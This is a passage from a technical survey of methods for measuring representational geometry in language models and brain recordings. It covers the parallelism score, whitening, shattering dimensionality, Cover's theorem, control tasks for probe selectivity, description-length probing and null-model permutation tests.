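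Rescaling a coordinate changes a probe's weights in the opposite way to a coding direction. When the third coordinate of the bent square doubles, the probe trained on each polarity needs half as much weight on that coordinate to give the same outputs. The cosine between the two probes' weights then rises from 0.60 to 0.88, while the cosine between the coding directions falls to 0. Comparing the weights of two probes therefore does not measure PS unless the probes point along the differences of means.

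Z-scoring therefore affects PS as well as CCGP. Whitening goes further: it rescales and mixes the axes so that a chosen covariance matrix becomes the identity. For the bent square with noise of 0.5, the results are:

| Treatment of the activations | PS of truth |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Z-scoring each unit | 0.23 |
| Rotating the first and third axes by 45 degrees, then z-scoring | 0.60 |
| Whitening with the covariance of all activations | 0.23 |
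| Whitening with the covariance of the noise | 0.60 |

Z-scoring lowers PS here because it stretches the third unit, which varies least, the most, and this magnifies the interaction. It also reduces the transfer accuracy of a difference-of-means probe from 91% to 68%. Logistic regression stays at 91% if it has enough data and no penalty on large weights, since the effect of such a penalty depends on the scale of the axes. After the rotation, the first and third units have equal variances, and z-scoring no longer changes the angle. Two researchers who z-score the same geometry can therefore report PS values of 0.23 and 0.60 if the variables align differently with the units.

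One practical reason to rescale the axes before computing PS is that a few outlier dimensions dominate the variance of transformer activations (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026, *Concepts Whisper*). If such a dimension shifts with truth in every condition, it can bring PS close to 1 even when the shifts in the other dimensions differ between conditions.

An advantage of whitening with the noise covariance is that, when the noise is Gaussian and has the same shape in every condition, logistic regression on the original activations is equivalent to a difference-of-means probe on the whitened ones. In the tetrahedron with extra noise, whitening raises PS from 0 to 0.80, and Yang and colleagues' formula then gives 95% accuracy, which matches logistic regression. Whitening also turns the square with correlated noise into a parallelogram, which explains the tilted probe. The drawback is again the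 number of texts needed to estimate the noise.

Park and colleagues chose an inner product for different reasons. A language model predicts the next token from the dot products between its final activation λ and the unembedding vector γ of each token in its vocabulary. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A leaves these dot products, and hence the predictions, unchanged. The training objective therefore gives no reason to prefer the ordinary cosine. Yao and colleagues describe a similar freedom in attention, where a model compares query vectors with key vectors. The PS of queries or keys can change without changing what the model computes. This freedom does not affect the residual stream.

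Park and colleagues propose a causal inner product, in which any two concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. For example, a word can be English or French and, separately, male or female. English-to-French and English-to-Russian cannot vary independently, so they do not qualify. To estimate the inner product, they assume that two concepts that do qualify are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. This leads to the formula γᵀΣ⁻¹γ′ for two directions γ and γ′ in unembedding space, where Σ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent method, which is to multiply each direction by Σ^(−1/2) and then take the ordinary dot product.

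This recipe is for unembedding vectors, which, as *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, do not depend on the input. PS needs an inner product for activations, and the matching formula is λᵀΣλ′, with Σ in place of its inverse. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) applies this formula by multiplying differences between activations by Σ^(1/2), which stretches the axes that the first recipe shrinks. Acharya and colleagues found that difference-of-means directions in the final layer lie mostly along axes where the unembedding vectors vary little. This tendency was stronger than for random directions in 13 of 17 models. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) would magnify a coding direction's components along those axes, while multiplying by Σ^(1/2) would suppress them. Park and colleagues' argument does not establish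 which recipe to use for the middle layers, where most probing takes place.

Evidence for the causal inner product as the right choice is mixed. Acharya and colleagues used it to carry concept directions from one language to another, and it beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of cases. A version with random axes in place of those of Σ did so in 51.0%. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum critique, reports that the right angles in Park and colleagues' work appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. A right angle between truth and polarity under this inner product is therefore weak evidence that a model represents the two separately. The choice made little difference in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), which reached similar conclusions about Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors with and without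 whitening. Computing PS both ways takes little compute and shows whether a result depends on the choice.

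## Shattering dimensionality in wide layers

Shattering dimensionality (SD) is the decoding accuracy of a linear classifier, averaged over all balanced dichotomies of the conditions. Four conditions have three such dichotomies, and eight have 35. SD is a single number for the whole set of conditions, unlike cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) and the parallelism score, which each describe one variable. The name comes from learning theory, where a family of surfaces "shatters" a set of points if it can split them in every possible way.

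A neuron that sums its weighted inputs and fires above a threshold is a linear classifier. Neuroscientists value high SD because it lets such a neuron learn to respond to almost any grouping of the conditions by changing only its own input weights. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, describing the prefrontal recordings of Rigotti and colleagues, notes that the number of possible groupings grows exponentially with the dimensionality of the population's activity. If the activity formed a flat square, no single neuron of this kind could learn a reward rule based on exclusive-or (XOR). Low SD is less of a limit in a language model, because later layers can compute XOR.

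### Adding XOR to the running example

In the running example, a probe decodes truth and polarity with 98% accuracy for every value of c. The XOR groups are 2c apart in height, so with noise of 0.5, XOR accuracy is Φ(2c). The last column gives the CCGP of truth across polarity, using matched pairs.

| c | Accuracy for XOR | SD | CCGP of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
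| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The 0.50 in the first row applies to a probe trained in the usual way, for example by logistic regression. A line that cuts off one corner of the square would classify about 70% of the examples correctly, but logistic regression does not produce that line because its loss heavily penalizes the large error at the opposite corner.

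SD and CCGP are both above 0.90 between about c = 0.33 and c = 0.53. Lowering the noise to 0.1 widens this range to between 0.05 and 0.91. The two scores need not trade off, because a high SD requires an interaction that is large compared with the noise, while a high CCGP requires one that is small compared with the main effect of truth. When the noise is much smaller than the main effect, many values of c meet both requirements. Bernardi and colleagues likewise found in simulations that a wide range of distorted squares and cubes had high SD and high CCGP for several variables at once.

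### Comparison with a perfect cube

A very simple geometry can produce an SD of 0.75. In a perfect cube with sides of length 2 and noise of 0.5, a plane can separate only seven of the 35 balanced dichotomies: the three named variables and four rules of the "at least two of three criteria" kind. Logistic regression gets about three-quarters of the examples right on another 24 dichotomies and stays at 0.50 only on the four XORs. The average over all 35 is 0.75. If the noise increases until each named variable has a CCGP of 0.80 with a support vector machine (SVM), SD falls to 0.67.

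Bernardi and colleagues reported the following values for their monkeys:

| Area | SD, early window | SD, late window |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC) | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 0.74 | 0.88 |

In their digit-classifying network, SD was 0.96.

To find out whether a cube could explain the values measured in the monkeys, they simulated a perfectly factorized representation, in which each variable has its own axis and the variables don't interact. They put the eight condition means at the corners of a box and added Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction. They then adjusted the lengths of the sides until the CCGP of context, value and action matched the recordings on average. In 100 simulations for each area and window, the simulated SD never reached the measured SD, which was more than ten standard deviations above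 the simulated average.

This is strong evidence against a factorized box with that kind of noise, but the gap overstates the role of the dichotomies that a box cannot separate. For example, the same method can be applied to the bent square (c = 0.5), which has a CCGP of 0.91 and an SD of 0.93. A flat square must be smaller to match that CCGP, so its decoding accuracy for truth and polarity is 0.91, compared with 0.98 for the bent square, and its SD is 0.77. Over a quarter of the difference in SD therefore comes from truth and polarity rather than XOR.

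The problem is more serious for the DLPFC in the late window, where CCGP for context was at chance but decoding accuracy was about 0.9. A box can match that CCGP only if it is almost flat along the context axis, which makes context nearly impossible to decode. A box therefore cannot fit both scores, even if SD is ignored.

### Cover's function-counting theorem

A wide layer can have a high SD for a purely geometric reason. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the ways in which a hyperplane can split a set of points. For p points in general position in d dimensions, the number of labelings that a hyperplane can separate is

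2 × [ C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, d) ]

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n, and is zero if i is greater than n. General position means that no three points lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to d + 1 points on a hyperplane. The formula counts each split twice, once for each way of naming the two sides, and includes unbalanced splits. Textbooks often state the theorem for hyperplanes through the origin. A probe's constant k lets its hyperplane lie anywhere, which is equivalent to adding one dimension.

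Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time:

1. Take a labeling of the existing points that a hyperplane can separate.
2. If some separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side. The old labeling then produces two new ones.
3. Otherwise the new point can only be on one side, and the old labeling produces one new one.
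4. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom. The labelings in step 2 are therefore as numerous as the separable labelings of the existing points in one dimension fewer.
5. The new total is the old total plus the count from step 4. Applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula.

For the flat square, p is 4 and d is 2, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labelings. The missing two are XOR and its reverse. The bent square has d = 3, which adds one more term and gives all 16.

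When there are no more than d + 1 points, the sum includes every term and equals 2^(p−1), so every one of the 2^p labelings is linearly separable. In a layer with 4,096 units, this holds for up to 4,097 points. Eight condition means are far below this limit, so only noise keeps their SD below 1.

Eight points in general position in three dimensions have 128 separable labelings, but the corners of a cube have only 104, because each face and diagonal plane contains four corners. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that the exact number is harder to find for points that are not in general position. An exact cube in 4,096 dimensions would have the same inseparable dichotomies. But the means of real activations are very unlikely to form an exact cube, and even a slight distortion can make every dichotomy separable in principle.

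Cover also asked when a separating hyperplane determines the label of a new point. Suppose a probe is trained on six condition means in 4,096 dimensions and tested on a seventh, with all seven in general position. However the six are labeled, some of the hyperplanes that separate them put the seventh mean on one side and some put it on the other, so we cannot tell from separability whether the probe will generalize.

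### Width, noise and the number of texts

The theorem does not specify how far apart the points are, and a tiny separation is useless if the noise is large. Width can reduce this problem, just as it can improve transfer. If a layer of about 4,096 units contains 1,365 copies of the running example's three units, each with independent noise, the means are about 37 times as far apart relative to the noise. An interaction of only c = 0.05 is then enough to decode XOR with 99.99% accuracy. SD is close to 1 even though the shape is almost a perfect square, with a parallelism score of 0.995. SD is also close to 1 for the tetrahedron, which has a parallelism score of 0.

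A real layer gains less from its width because its noise is not independent across units. Even so, shattering dimensionality on a small grid may barely distinguish one wide layer from another.

Having too few texts lowers SD, as it lowers the parallelism score. If the bent square occupies three of 4,096 dimensions, with noise of 0.5 in all of them, a difference-of-means probe trained on 100 texts per condition gives an SD of about 0.78 instead of 0.93. With 10,000 texts per condition, SD is about 0.93 again. The accuracies also have to be measured on texts outside the training set, since a probe can fit any labeling of a few thousand texts. For the same reason, researchers compare probes' accuracies with those on control tasks that have random labels.

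To compare layers or models by SD, a researcher should at least use the same texts and the same number of them. The test gets harder only slowly as conditions are added. By Cover's count, half of all labelings are separable when there are two points for each adjustable weight. For a probe with 4,096 weights and a constant, that happens at 8,194 points. To get close to that, a grid would need thirteen two-valued variables, which give 8,192 conditions, and the researcher could test only a random sample of the dichotomies.

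Reducing the number of dimensions is easier. For eight points in general position, a hyperplane can separate half of the labelings in three dimensions, 77% in four, 94% in five and all of them in seven. Projecting every layer's activations to three or four dimensions would make SD more informative about how the conditions are arranged, although the result depends on how the researcher chooses those dimensions.

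### Measurements on language models

Very few researchers have computed SD on language models. Zeng and Wang's study may be the only one to decode every balanced dichotomy of a design. They decoded all 35 in each of 11 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They plotted the individual accuracies but did not report their average, and used the name SD only when describing their label-shuffle baseline.

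Zeng and Wang usually joined the activations from all the intermediate layers into one vector, then kept enough principal components to explain 95% of the variance. Principal components are perpendicular axes ordered by how much the data vary along them. With eight conditions, seven components are enough to make every dichotomy separable in principle, so this step is unlikely to remove the advantage of width. But it can remove a small, readable interaction. In the running example with c = 0.3 and noise of 0.05, a probe can decode XOR without error, but the third axis accounts for only 4.4% of the variance. Keeping 95% would discard that axis and lower SD from 1.00 to 0.83.

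Other researchers have measured a related quantity, manifold capacity, which accounts for width directly. It is based on how many dimensions a random projection must keep for the classes to remain linearly separable. Classes that stay separable in fewer dimensions have a higher capacity.

Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this measure to models solving problems step by step in writing. In one task, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluated 256 nested logical expressions, each with 31 intermediate results. At many points in the written solution, Chun and colleagues grouped the activations by whether a particular intermediate result was true or false. The capacity is 2/N*, where N* is the number of dimensions needed to separate the two groups.

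Capacity rose sharply just before the model wrote the result, then dropped. It rose again, but less, when the model used the result in a later step. The accuracy of ordinary linear probes stayed high long after the first peak. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, although gpt-oss-20b evaluated all 31 steps correctly in only 66% of the expressions. This is good evidence that high probe accuracy in a wide layer can hide large changes in geometry. But each capacity concerns one true-or-false variable, so it does not show how many other groupings the same activations support.

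*The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) uses a version of capacity averaged over splits that each separate one class from the rest. Eight conditions give eight such splits, compared with 35 balanced dichotomies. In a factorized representation with the conditions at the corners of a cube, a plane can cut off any single corner, so all eight one-versus-rest splits are separable before projection, while 28 of the 35 balanced dichotomies are not. A high capacity of this kind therefore does not imply a high SD.

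### Principal components and dimensionality

More researchers have estimated the dimensionality of language model activations from principal components. A common estimate is the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. If the variance is spread equally over D components, the ratio is D. Chun and colleagues found values of around 10 throughout the written solutions.

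Despite its name, SD is an accuracy, not a number of dimensions. It measures whether a probe can tell the conditions apart, while the participation ratio measures how evenly the variance is spread, without using the conditions. A direction with very little variance can strongly affect SD if the noise along it is even smaller. In the example with c = 0.3 and noise of 0.05, the participation ratio is about 2.2, but SD is 1.00. Bernardi and colleagues saw a similar difference in their recordings, especially before the image appeared, when SD was high but an estimate based on principal components was low. Both increased afterward.

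The participation ratio can also be high while SD is low. If the flat square has noise of 0.5 in all 4,096 dimensions, the participation ratio of the individual activations is about 4,064, because nearly all the variance is noise, but SD is only 0.82 even with unlimited data. The participation ratio of the four condition means alone is 2, so researchers have to report which points they used for the estimate.

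The participation ratio is also sensitive to the amount of data. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the usual estimate γ̂ approximately follows

1/γ̂ ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

where P is the number of texts, Q is the number of units and γ is the true value. With 100 texts, 4,096 units and a true value of 100, the estimate would be about 49. They propose a corrected estimator and apply it to a language model as well as to brain recordings.

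Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish the number of linear dimensions the data occupy from the number of independent variables needed to describe them. A twisted ring can extend through many linear dimensions, even though one variable, the angle, is enough to describe it. SD depends on how the points are arranged in the linear space, because a linear boundary may separate points on a twisted ring that it could not separate on a flat ring.

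The two kinds of dimensionality also behave differently in language models. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024), the linear dimensionality of activations in Llama, Mistral and all but one of the Pythia models correlated strongly with the compressed size of the input texts, a rough measure of their surface complexity, while the number of independent variables usually did not. A higher linear dimensionality may therefore reflect only greater surface variety in the texts, and does not by itself imply a higher SD for a particular set of conditions.

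## Control tasks and probe selectivity

When a layer is wide enough for a probe to learn almost any division of a few conditions, success with one division is weak evidence that the layer is organized around it. Language researchers ran into the same problem with part-of-speech probes, which predict a tag such as "noun" or "verb" from the activation at a word. Such a probe might detect something that verbs have in common, or it might identify each word and output that word's usual tag. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that maps "walk" to "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence.

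In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorizing words. They note that if activations preserve the whole text, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. High accuracy may then reflect what the probe learned in training rather than anything the model did with the text. Their control task keeps the activations and probe design but replaces the labels with random ones.

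### Random labels for word types

For part-of-speech tagging, the procedure is:

1. List the word types in the corpus. A word type is a distinct word, such as "walk", and each occurrence of it is a token.
2. Draw a random tag for each type from the 45 real tags, keeping their real frequencies.
3. Give every token the tag of its type, whatever the context. If "walk" draws "adverb", every "walk" in the training and test sentences is an adverb.
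4. Train a probe on these labels and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.
5. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

All tokens of the same word type must share a label. If every token had its own random label, no probe could beat guessing on the test sentences. With one label per type, a probe that identifies "walk" can predict its label in a new sentence, but it has to learn each word's label separately. For words absent from the training sentences, it can only guess.

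Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for finding a word's grammatical parent, the word it depends on. They randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. To design a control task for a truth probe, a researcher would first have to decide what the probe might memorize. For instance, it could memorize that the pair Paris and France is labeled "true", so the control task could give each city–country pair a random label that stays the same across wordings.

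### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers above a layer of context-free word vectors. They trained probes on the first recurrent layer with 39,832 sentences. The multilayer probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Probe | Tags: real | Tags: control | Selectivity | Parents: real | Parents: control | Selectivity |
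|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (bilinear for parents) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

For tagging, adding one hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so the extra capacity went almost entirely to memorization. The case for the simpler probe is weaker for predicting grammatical parents, where a hidden layer also raised accuracy on the real task by 3.3 points, probably because the activations contain some syntactic information that a bilinear probe cannot extract.

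Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the control accuracy for tags from 92.8% to 80.6%, while accuracy on the real tags fell by 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences or penalizing large weights could also make probes more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it usually did not make probes more selective.

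Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. For linear tagging probes, the results were:

| Activations | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Earlier studies had concluded from accuracy that layer 1 represents parts of speech better than layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words may be easier to identify in layer 1, so a probe could score well there by memorizing each word's tag. Memorization would also explain why an untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors nearly matches layer 2. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because a probe that can memorize random labels may still use a general rule when the real labels follow one.

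### Flexibility or a warning

With two equally likely labels, a control task would randomly divide the word types into two groups of roughly equal size. If each word type were a condition, the control accuracy averaged over many such divisions would be almost the same as the shattering dimensionality (SD), apart from the extra weight of frequent words. With 45 labels, the accuracy is on a different scale, but the task still tests how well a probe can fit random labelings. ELMo's layers have 1,024 units, far fewer than the number of word types, so by Cover's theorem a linear probe cannot fit most random labelings perfectly.

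Neuroscientists would count high control accuracy, like high SD, as flexibility, because a decoder can be trained to read out nearly any grouping. But this also makes high accuracy for parts of speech poor evidence that training made them decodable, so probing researchers treat high control accuracy as a warning. The untrained network had the highest control accuracy of the three, so this flexibility does not require any learning about language.

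*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) applied random labels to BERT as neuroscientists do, assigning each class of activations a random plus or minus to measure manifold capacity. In that work, high capacity is a strength of the representation, whereas Hewitt and Liang would treat an easily learned random labeling as a weakness of the probe.

The running example shows why low selectivity should not count against a variable. Taking SD as the control accuracy, the results for truth are:

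| Arrangement | Decoding accuracy | SD | Difference | CCGP across polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat square, noise 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Tetrahedron, noise 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Bent square (c = 0.5), noise 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The difference is zero both for the tetrahedron, where a truth probe fails on the other polarity, and for the bent square with little noise, where the probe transfers almost perfectly.

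### Testing on new words

Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is measured on conditions absent from the training data, so memorizing the training labels does not help a probe. If the conditions are word types, a random label for a new word is unrelated to the labels the probe has learned, so control accuracy falls to chance for any probe, however powerful. Real labels can still transfer if, for example, verbs share a direction in activation space.

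*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar et al., 2026) used such a split for five of its twelve tasks on Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, two open-weight models. In these five tasks, probes predicted statistics such as how common a word or short sequence of words is, and no sequence appeared in both the training and test sets. The control probes did worse than a constant guess at the average, so their scores were negative and selectivity was higher than the real score. With a split like this, the real score alone is easier to interpret than selectivity.

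*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does not use a control task. Its probes predict how often a given letter occurs in a word. This count depends only on the word, so a probe could memorize it for each word. Testing the probe on words it was not trained on guards against this more directly than a control task does.

But neither new test conditions nor random labels protect against a surface feature that varies with the label in every condition. Wang and colleagues also trained probes to report whether the upcoming verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They split 29,985 sentences so that no sentence beginning appeared in both the training and test sets. A rule that used only the last word before the verb, and no activations, was still right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always guessing the more common answer.

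A likely reason is that the sentences all contained attractors, nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number. A plural noun just before the verb, as in "The key to the cabinets", therefore often means that the subject is singular. Holding out the last words too would stop a probe from memorizing them, but new plural nouns would still end in "-s", which the probe could use.

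A probe with high selectivity may still use a cue that word-type labels don't measure, such as the neighbouring word, so Barez and colleagues make too strong a claim when they take high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the target property. A better check is a baseline given only the suspected cue. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) holds out whole types of scenario and also compares its probes with classifiers trained on lexical features.

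### The debate over powerful probes

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe should be weak. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which an activation R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. The average number of bits a probe needs per label cannot be lower than H(T | R). Subtracting that average from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound. On this account, a probe learning the task is the same as the activations encoding it.

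The argument is valid, but it also makes mutual information a poor measure of what a model has learned. Pimentel and colleagues prove that if every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the labels as the sentences do. The same would be true of an untrained network that produced different activations for every sentence. They conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, but they do not offer a way to measure this.

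They also object to the control task itself. A control task always gives "love" the same tag, even though the word can be a noun or a verb in English. The ideal solution to such a task is a lookup table that returns the training label for any word seen in training and the most common label for any other word. Maximizing selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorizing, even though people have to memorize words to know a language.

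"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" compares a word's activation with a context-free vector for the same word, as an alternative to using random labels. In multilingual BERT, the activations gave more information about parts of speech than the context-free vectors in only five of eleven languages. In English the gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. For grammatical relations the gain was at most about 12%, again in English. This baseline isolates the contribution of context better than random labels do, because it uses the real task.

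*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. It had the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite ranking. Activations encode the word's identity, so they also contribute to accuracy on random tags. That fits the comparison with SD, which neuroscientists treat as a property of the activity rather than the decoder.

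Restricting the probe involves an assumption about what later components can compute from the representation. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a simple probe can reveal whether information has a form that later components can easily use. On the flat square, a linear probe decodes exclusive-or (XOR) with an accuracy of 0.50, but a multilayer probe can reach 0.96, which would raise SD from 0.82 to 0.97. The linear probe's result suits a single neuron that sums its inputs, while the multilayer probe's is more relevant to a transformer's MLP module, which has a hidden layer.

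### Description-length probing

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily labels can be extracted from activations. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, including the bits needed to convey the probe. The message is shorter when a simple rule works for most words than when the sender has to list many individual cases.

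Their online code sends the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first block without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and they repeat this until all the labels are through. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total is

t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations)

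where pᵢ is the probability given by the probe after i blocks. A probe that learns from few examples gives a shorter code. A second method, the variational code, transmits the weights of the probe explicitly and spends fewer bits on weights that need less precision.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo, using the probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 is the context-free word vectors, and the code lengths are for the online code:

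| Layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Real code, kilobits | Control code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at this layer was higher for the random tags in eight, and their code was longer in all ten. The variational and online codes agreed. These results are strong evidence that description length depends less on the design of the probe than selectivity does.

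The online code works partly because it tests the probe on new words. When a word first appears, the probe can often predict its real tag from similar words, but it can only guess at a randomly assigned one. The method still relies on an assumption about the reader, since both sides must agree on a type of probe and a way to train it. It can also miss a failure to transfer. On the tetrahedron, labels for truth, polarity and XOR would all have equally short codes, even though a truth probe trained on one polarity performs at chance on the other.

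### Control labels on newer models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, applied random word labels to 25 models. One of their tasks was to identify a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. For linear probes on English text, the accuracies at the start of the network and halfway through were:

| Model | Real, start | Control, start | Real, halfway | Control, halfway |
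|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.912 | 0.871 | 0.974 | 0.492 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.942 | 0.925 | 0.974 | 0.558 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.856 | 0.966 | 0.428 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.936 | 0.805 | 0.963 | 0.398 |

Accuracy on the real labels changes little with depth, but accuracy on the control labels drops by 0.37 or more in every row. Probes on the middle layers are therefore less able to fit arbitrary groupings of words, and they give better evidence about inflection. Multilayer probes were less selective on average, as in ELMo. Halfway through Llama-3-8B, a multilayer probe gained 0.003 on the real labels and 0.071 on the control labels.

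For lexemes (the base form of a word, such as "walk" for "walked"), selectivity was low, and Li and Subramani attribute the high accuracy in early layers mostly to surface correlations. However, selectivity might be low even if they were wrong, because the form of a word nearly determines its lexeme, so the real task, like the control task, is a matter of identifying words. In Chinese, where words rarely change form, linear selectivity for lexemes was almost exactly zero.

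Negative selectivity can be just as hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found it throughout training for two syntactic properties, a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree and its distance from its parent. The probes could identify a word more easily than they could decode its place in the sentence. But selectivity still rose during training, so the probes were detecting something the models had learned.

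Many recent controls randomize labels example by example. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained three-way probes on the state of the evidence in retrieved documents. Across 13 models, accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.91 with real labels and about 0.33 with shuffled ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels, and its control probes for parity stayed at 0.50 while the real ones reached at least 0.9997. These results confirm that the assumed chance level is correct, but they do not measure memorization as Hewitt and Liang's task does. Even a very powerful probe would score at chance on these controls, because no item recurs with the same label in training and testing.

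A control task can also assign random labels to positions instead of words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. Against the within-position control, selectivity in AUROC averaged 0.284 in the Llama model and 0.263 in the Qwen model. All 50 probes in the main analysis had positive selectivity against this control, so position alone cannot explain their success.

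Control labels reversed a conclusion in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026). Multilayer probes for an object's colour had the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time in all six models, but control probes matched or beat the real ones in every model. In the base Llama model, a control probe scored 88.2% and the real probe 82.4%. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe can score well by listing common colours whatever the object is.

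## Null models and confounds

A control task shows how much a probe can memorize. Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) and the parallelism score (PS) need a different baseline, which is the score a layer would get if its conditions had no common arrangement. A null model supplies it: artificial or scrambled data that keep some properties of the real activations and lack others. The researcher scores many such data sets with the same code as the real one and computes

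p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the real score) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of null data sets. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives this formula and notes that p cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 data sets and 0.0099 for 100. A low p-value counts only against the null model in use, so the choice of null decides what the result means.

| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | What a higher real score supports |
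|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled across all examples | The activations, with all correlations between units | Every link between activations and labels | The activations carry information about the labels |
| Labels shuffled among examples that match on the other variables | The effects of the other variables | The link to one variable | The information concerns that variable, or something that varies with it |
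| Random geometry (Bernardi and colleagues) | The total variance between condition means and the shape of the noise | The arrangement of the means | The conditions are not at random locations |
| Dimensions permuted separately in each condition (Zeng and Wang) | The set of numbers in each activation and the relations between examples of one condition | Every alignment between conditions | The conditions have some directions in common |

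### Shuffled labels

Shuffling labels is a suitable null model for decoding accuracy, where the alternative explanation is that a probe found a chance pattern in a small sample. Zeng and Wang shuffle the two class labels of a dichotomy and repeat the cross-validation. The neuroscience paper *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* uses a stricter permutation test, which shuffles only the variable of interest among trials that match on the other variables. The equivalent for text would be to shuffle "true" and "false" labels separately within each combination of polarity and topic.

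A shuffle can miss leaks between training and test data. If a condition has fewer than 15 trials, Zeng and Wang sample with replacement. The same trial can then land in both the training and test folds, which raises decoding accuracy. The shuffle gives the two copies unrelated labels, so the leak does not raise the null scores. CCGP avoids this leak because its training and test trials come from different conditions.

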